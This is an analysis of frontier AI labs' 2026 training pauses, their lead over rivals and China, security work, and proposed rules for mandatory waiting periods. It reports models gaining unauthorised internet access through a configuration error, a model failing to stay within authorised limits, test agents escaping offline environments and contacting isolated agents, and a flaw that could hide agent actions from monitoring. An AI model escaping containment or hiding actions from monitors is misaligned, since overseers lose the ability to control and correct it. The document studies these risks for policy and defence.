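| Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability; riskier reinforcement learning environments | Announced 31 August | Several weeks |
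| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Halted by 28 September | Shelved |
| Anthropic | Pretraining (the first stage of training) of its next frontier model | November to January | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's September pause was the broadest. It began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, but continued the line and was publishing test results for GPT-6.2 Astra by 20 November.

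OpenAI's August and September training pauses total 25 days, or between a tenth and a seventh of the American lead over China. Anthropic's six-week pause is about a fifth of that lead. If the lead over China had been the limit, the companies could have paused for much longer. The pauses are much larger relative to the leads that American companies hold over one another. WPXI reports that Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart and their lead over China seldom exceeds six to 12 months.

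The Mythos delay also suggests that American competitors are the main limit. The lead over China hardly changed during the year, but Anthropic held back Mythos for four months when it was well ahead of everyone and delayed its next model by six weeks when its American rivals were closer. Delaying a release affects a company differently from delaying training, though, so the comparison is only suggestive. Competitors also did not wait for one another. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models.

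The length of OpenAI's September pause probably depended more on repairs than on any lead. The company resumed once it had tested and strengthened its defences. There is no sign that it had set aside a fixed number of months for the pause and resumed because they ran out.

Nobody outside Anthropic can verify its six-week delay. Tech Trenches notes that only the company knew the original date and will decide when the work is good enough to start training. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real.

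It did not obviously hurt Anthropic with investors. The company's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced it, according to WPXI, though Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the shares that same day.

### What the companies did with the time

Much of the work that OpenAI and Anthropic describe was on security. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for training and testing, and attempts by OpenAI's strongest models to break out of them. The attacking agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, according to the Tribune. They used these to escape the environments, reach the live internet and communicate with agents that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut models down. It said it had found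 no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

The tests also helped other companies. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. Its developers had fixed the cause in February without knowing it was a security problem, and released a new version only after OpenAI told them.

METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that they had found further weaknesses during an earlier review of OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

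According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic said it had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It said it had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and planned to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. Its alignment work included improving its training data and reinforcement learning environments, and checking whether new methods made models harder to monitor before adopting them.

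Amodei named four uses for extra time: better operations, alignment, interpretability and testing. Most of the work reported so far falls under better operations. In these cases the companies slowed down to gain security, whereas supporters of a protected lead expect security to come first and make a later slowdown possible. The new protections could still make a longer pause safer in 2027.

### Whether security supports restraint or replaces it

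The argument that security supports restraint is that a leader gains little by stopping if it expects a rival to steal its best model or imitate it within weeks, but can test for longer if its lead is secure. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* recommends protecting American secrets from Chinese espionage and preserving the compute advantage, and treats AI safety laws as compatible with both. Anthropic's handling of Mythos in the spring is the best example from 2026 of a company giving up part of its lead because it was ahead.

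The opposing view is that a leader with a longer lead will use it to get further ahead. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) considers the possibility that each extension of a lead is worth more than the last. In its example, a leader whose AI system is 5 per cent better than the opponent's might capture an extra 5 per cent of the world economy, while one whose system is 10 per cent better might capture 20 per cent. If payoffs grow this way, the leader has more reason to speed up after security improves than before.

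A company under pressure to stop can also promise better security and carry on, as OpenAI did on 1 October. That was reasonable if the danger was that models would escape during training, since better containment addresses that danger. It doesn't help with a model that behaves well in training and badly after release. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and that its lead over China is larger than Amodei acknowledges, so China is a weaker excuse for not slowing down. Amodei (2026) concedes part of this in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He writes that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, but that being ahead also accelerates the field.

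The figures for 2026 fit the opposing view better. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the increase to AI's own help. At that pace, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the remaining 46 weeks of the year would bring as much improvement as 92 weeks did before. Anthropic in fact delayed only one stage of training for one model, and it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The American lead over China also held steady, which is further evidence that companies spent little of it. But nobody can say how much faster they would have gone with a shorter lead, so this does not show that security caused them to speed up.

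### Rules that would make a company slow down

A company is more likely to spend a lead on safety if its nearest competitors have to do the same. Amodei now wants a law that would make all frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

The progress a company would lose during such a wait depends on how much the newest models speed up research. If AI help accounted for all of the doubling that METR found, and a company lost all of that help for 90 days, it would lose 45 days of progress at its new pace. It would lose less than that because its older models could still help. Two such waits in a year would set a company back by at most three months, which is more than most American companies' leads over one another but less than half of the lead over China.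 The law would affect all of those companies, so none would lose its place by obeying it.

The exemption for safety work is a weak point. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic decides for itself whether research counts as safety or capabilities. A tool that helps researchers find errors in a model's reasoning, for example, could be used for both.

Amodei would also let regulators block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he proposes no values for the thresholds. He wants a qualified government agency to set them, and wants the law paired with chip controls and limits on China's remote use of data centres. He describes Anthropic's present measures as experiments rather than lasting commitments, and says self-regulation is not enough because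 one company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

Thezvi supports much of this but doubts that rules on risk reports and testing would bind a company that wanted to evade them. He points out that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another for its own use. A fixed waiting period would be harder to evade than a duty to assess risks, because an embedded evaluator could check when a company started using a model. Without such a rule, a company decides when its lead is large enough to spend on safety, and Anthropic's February policy lets Anthropic decide what "significant" means.
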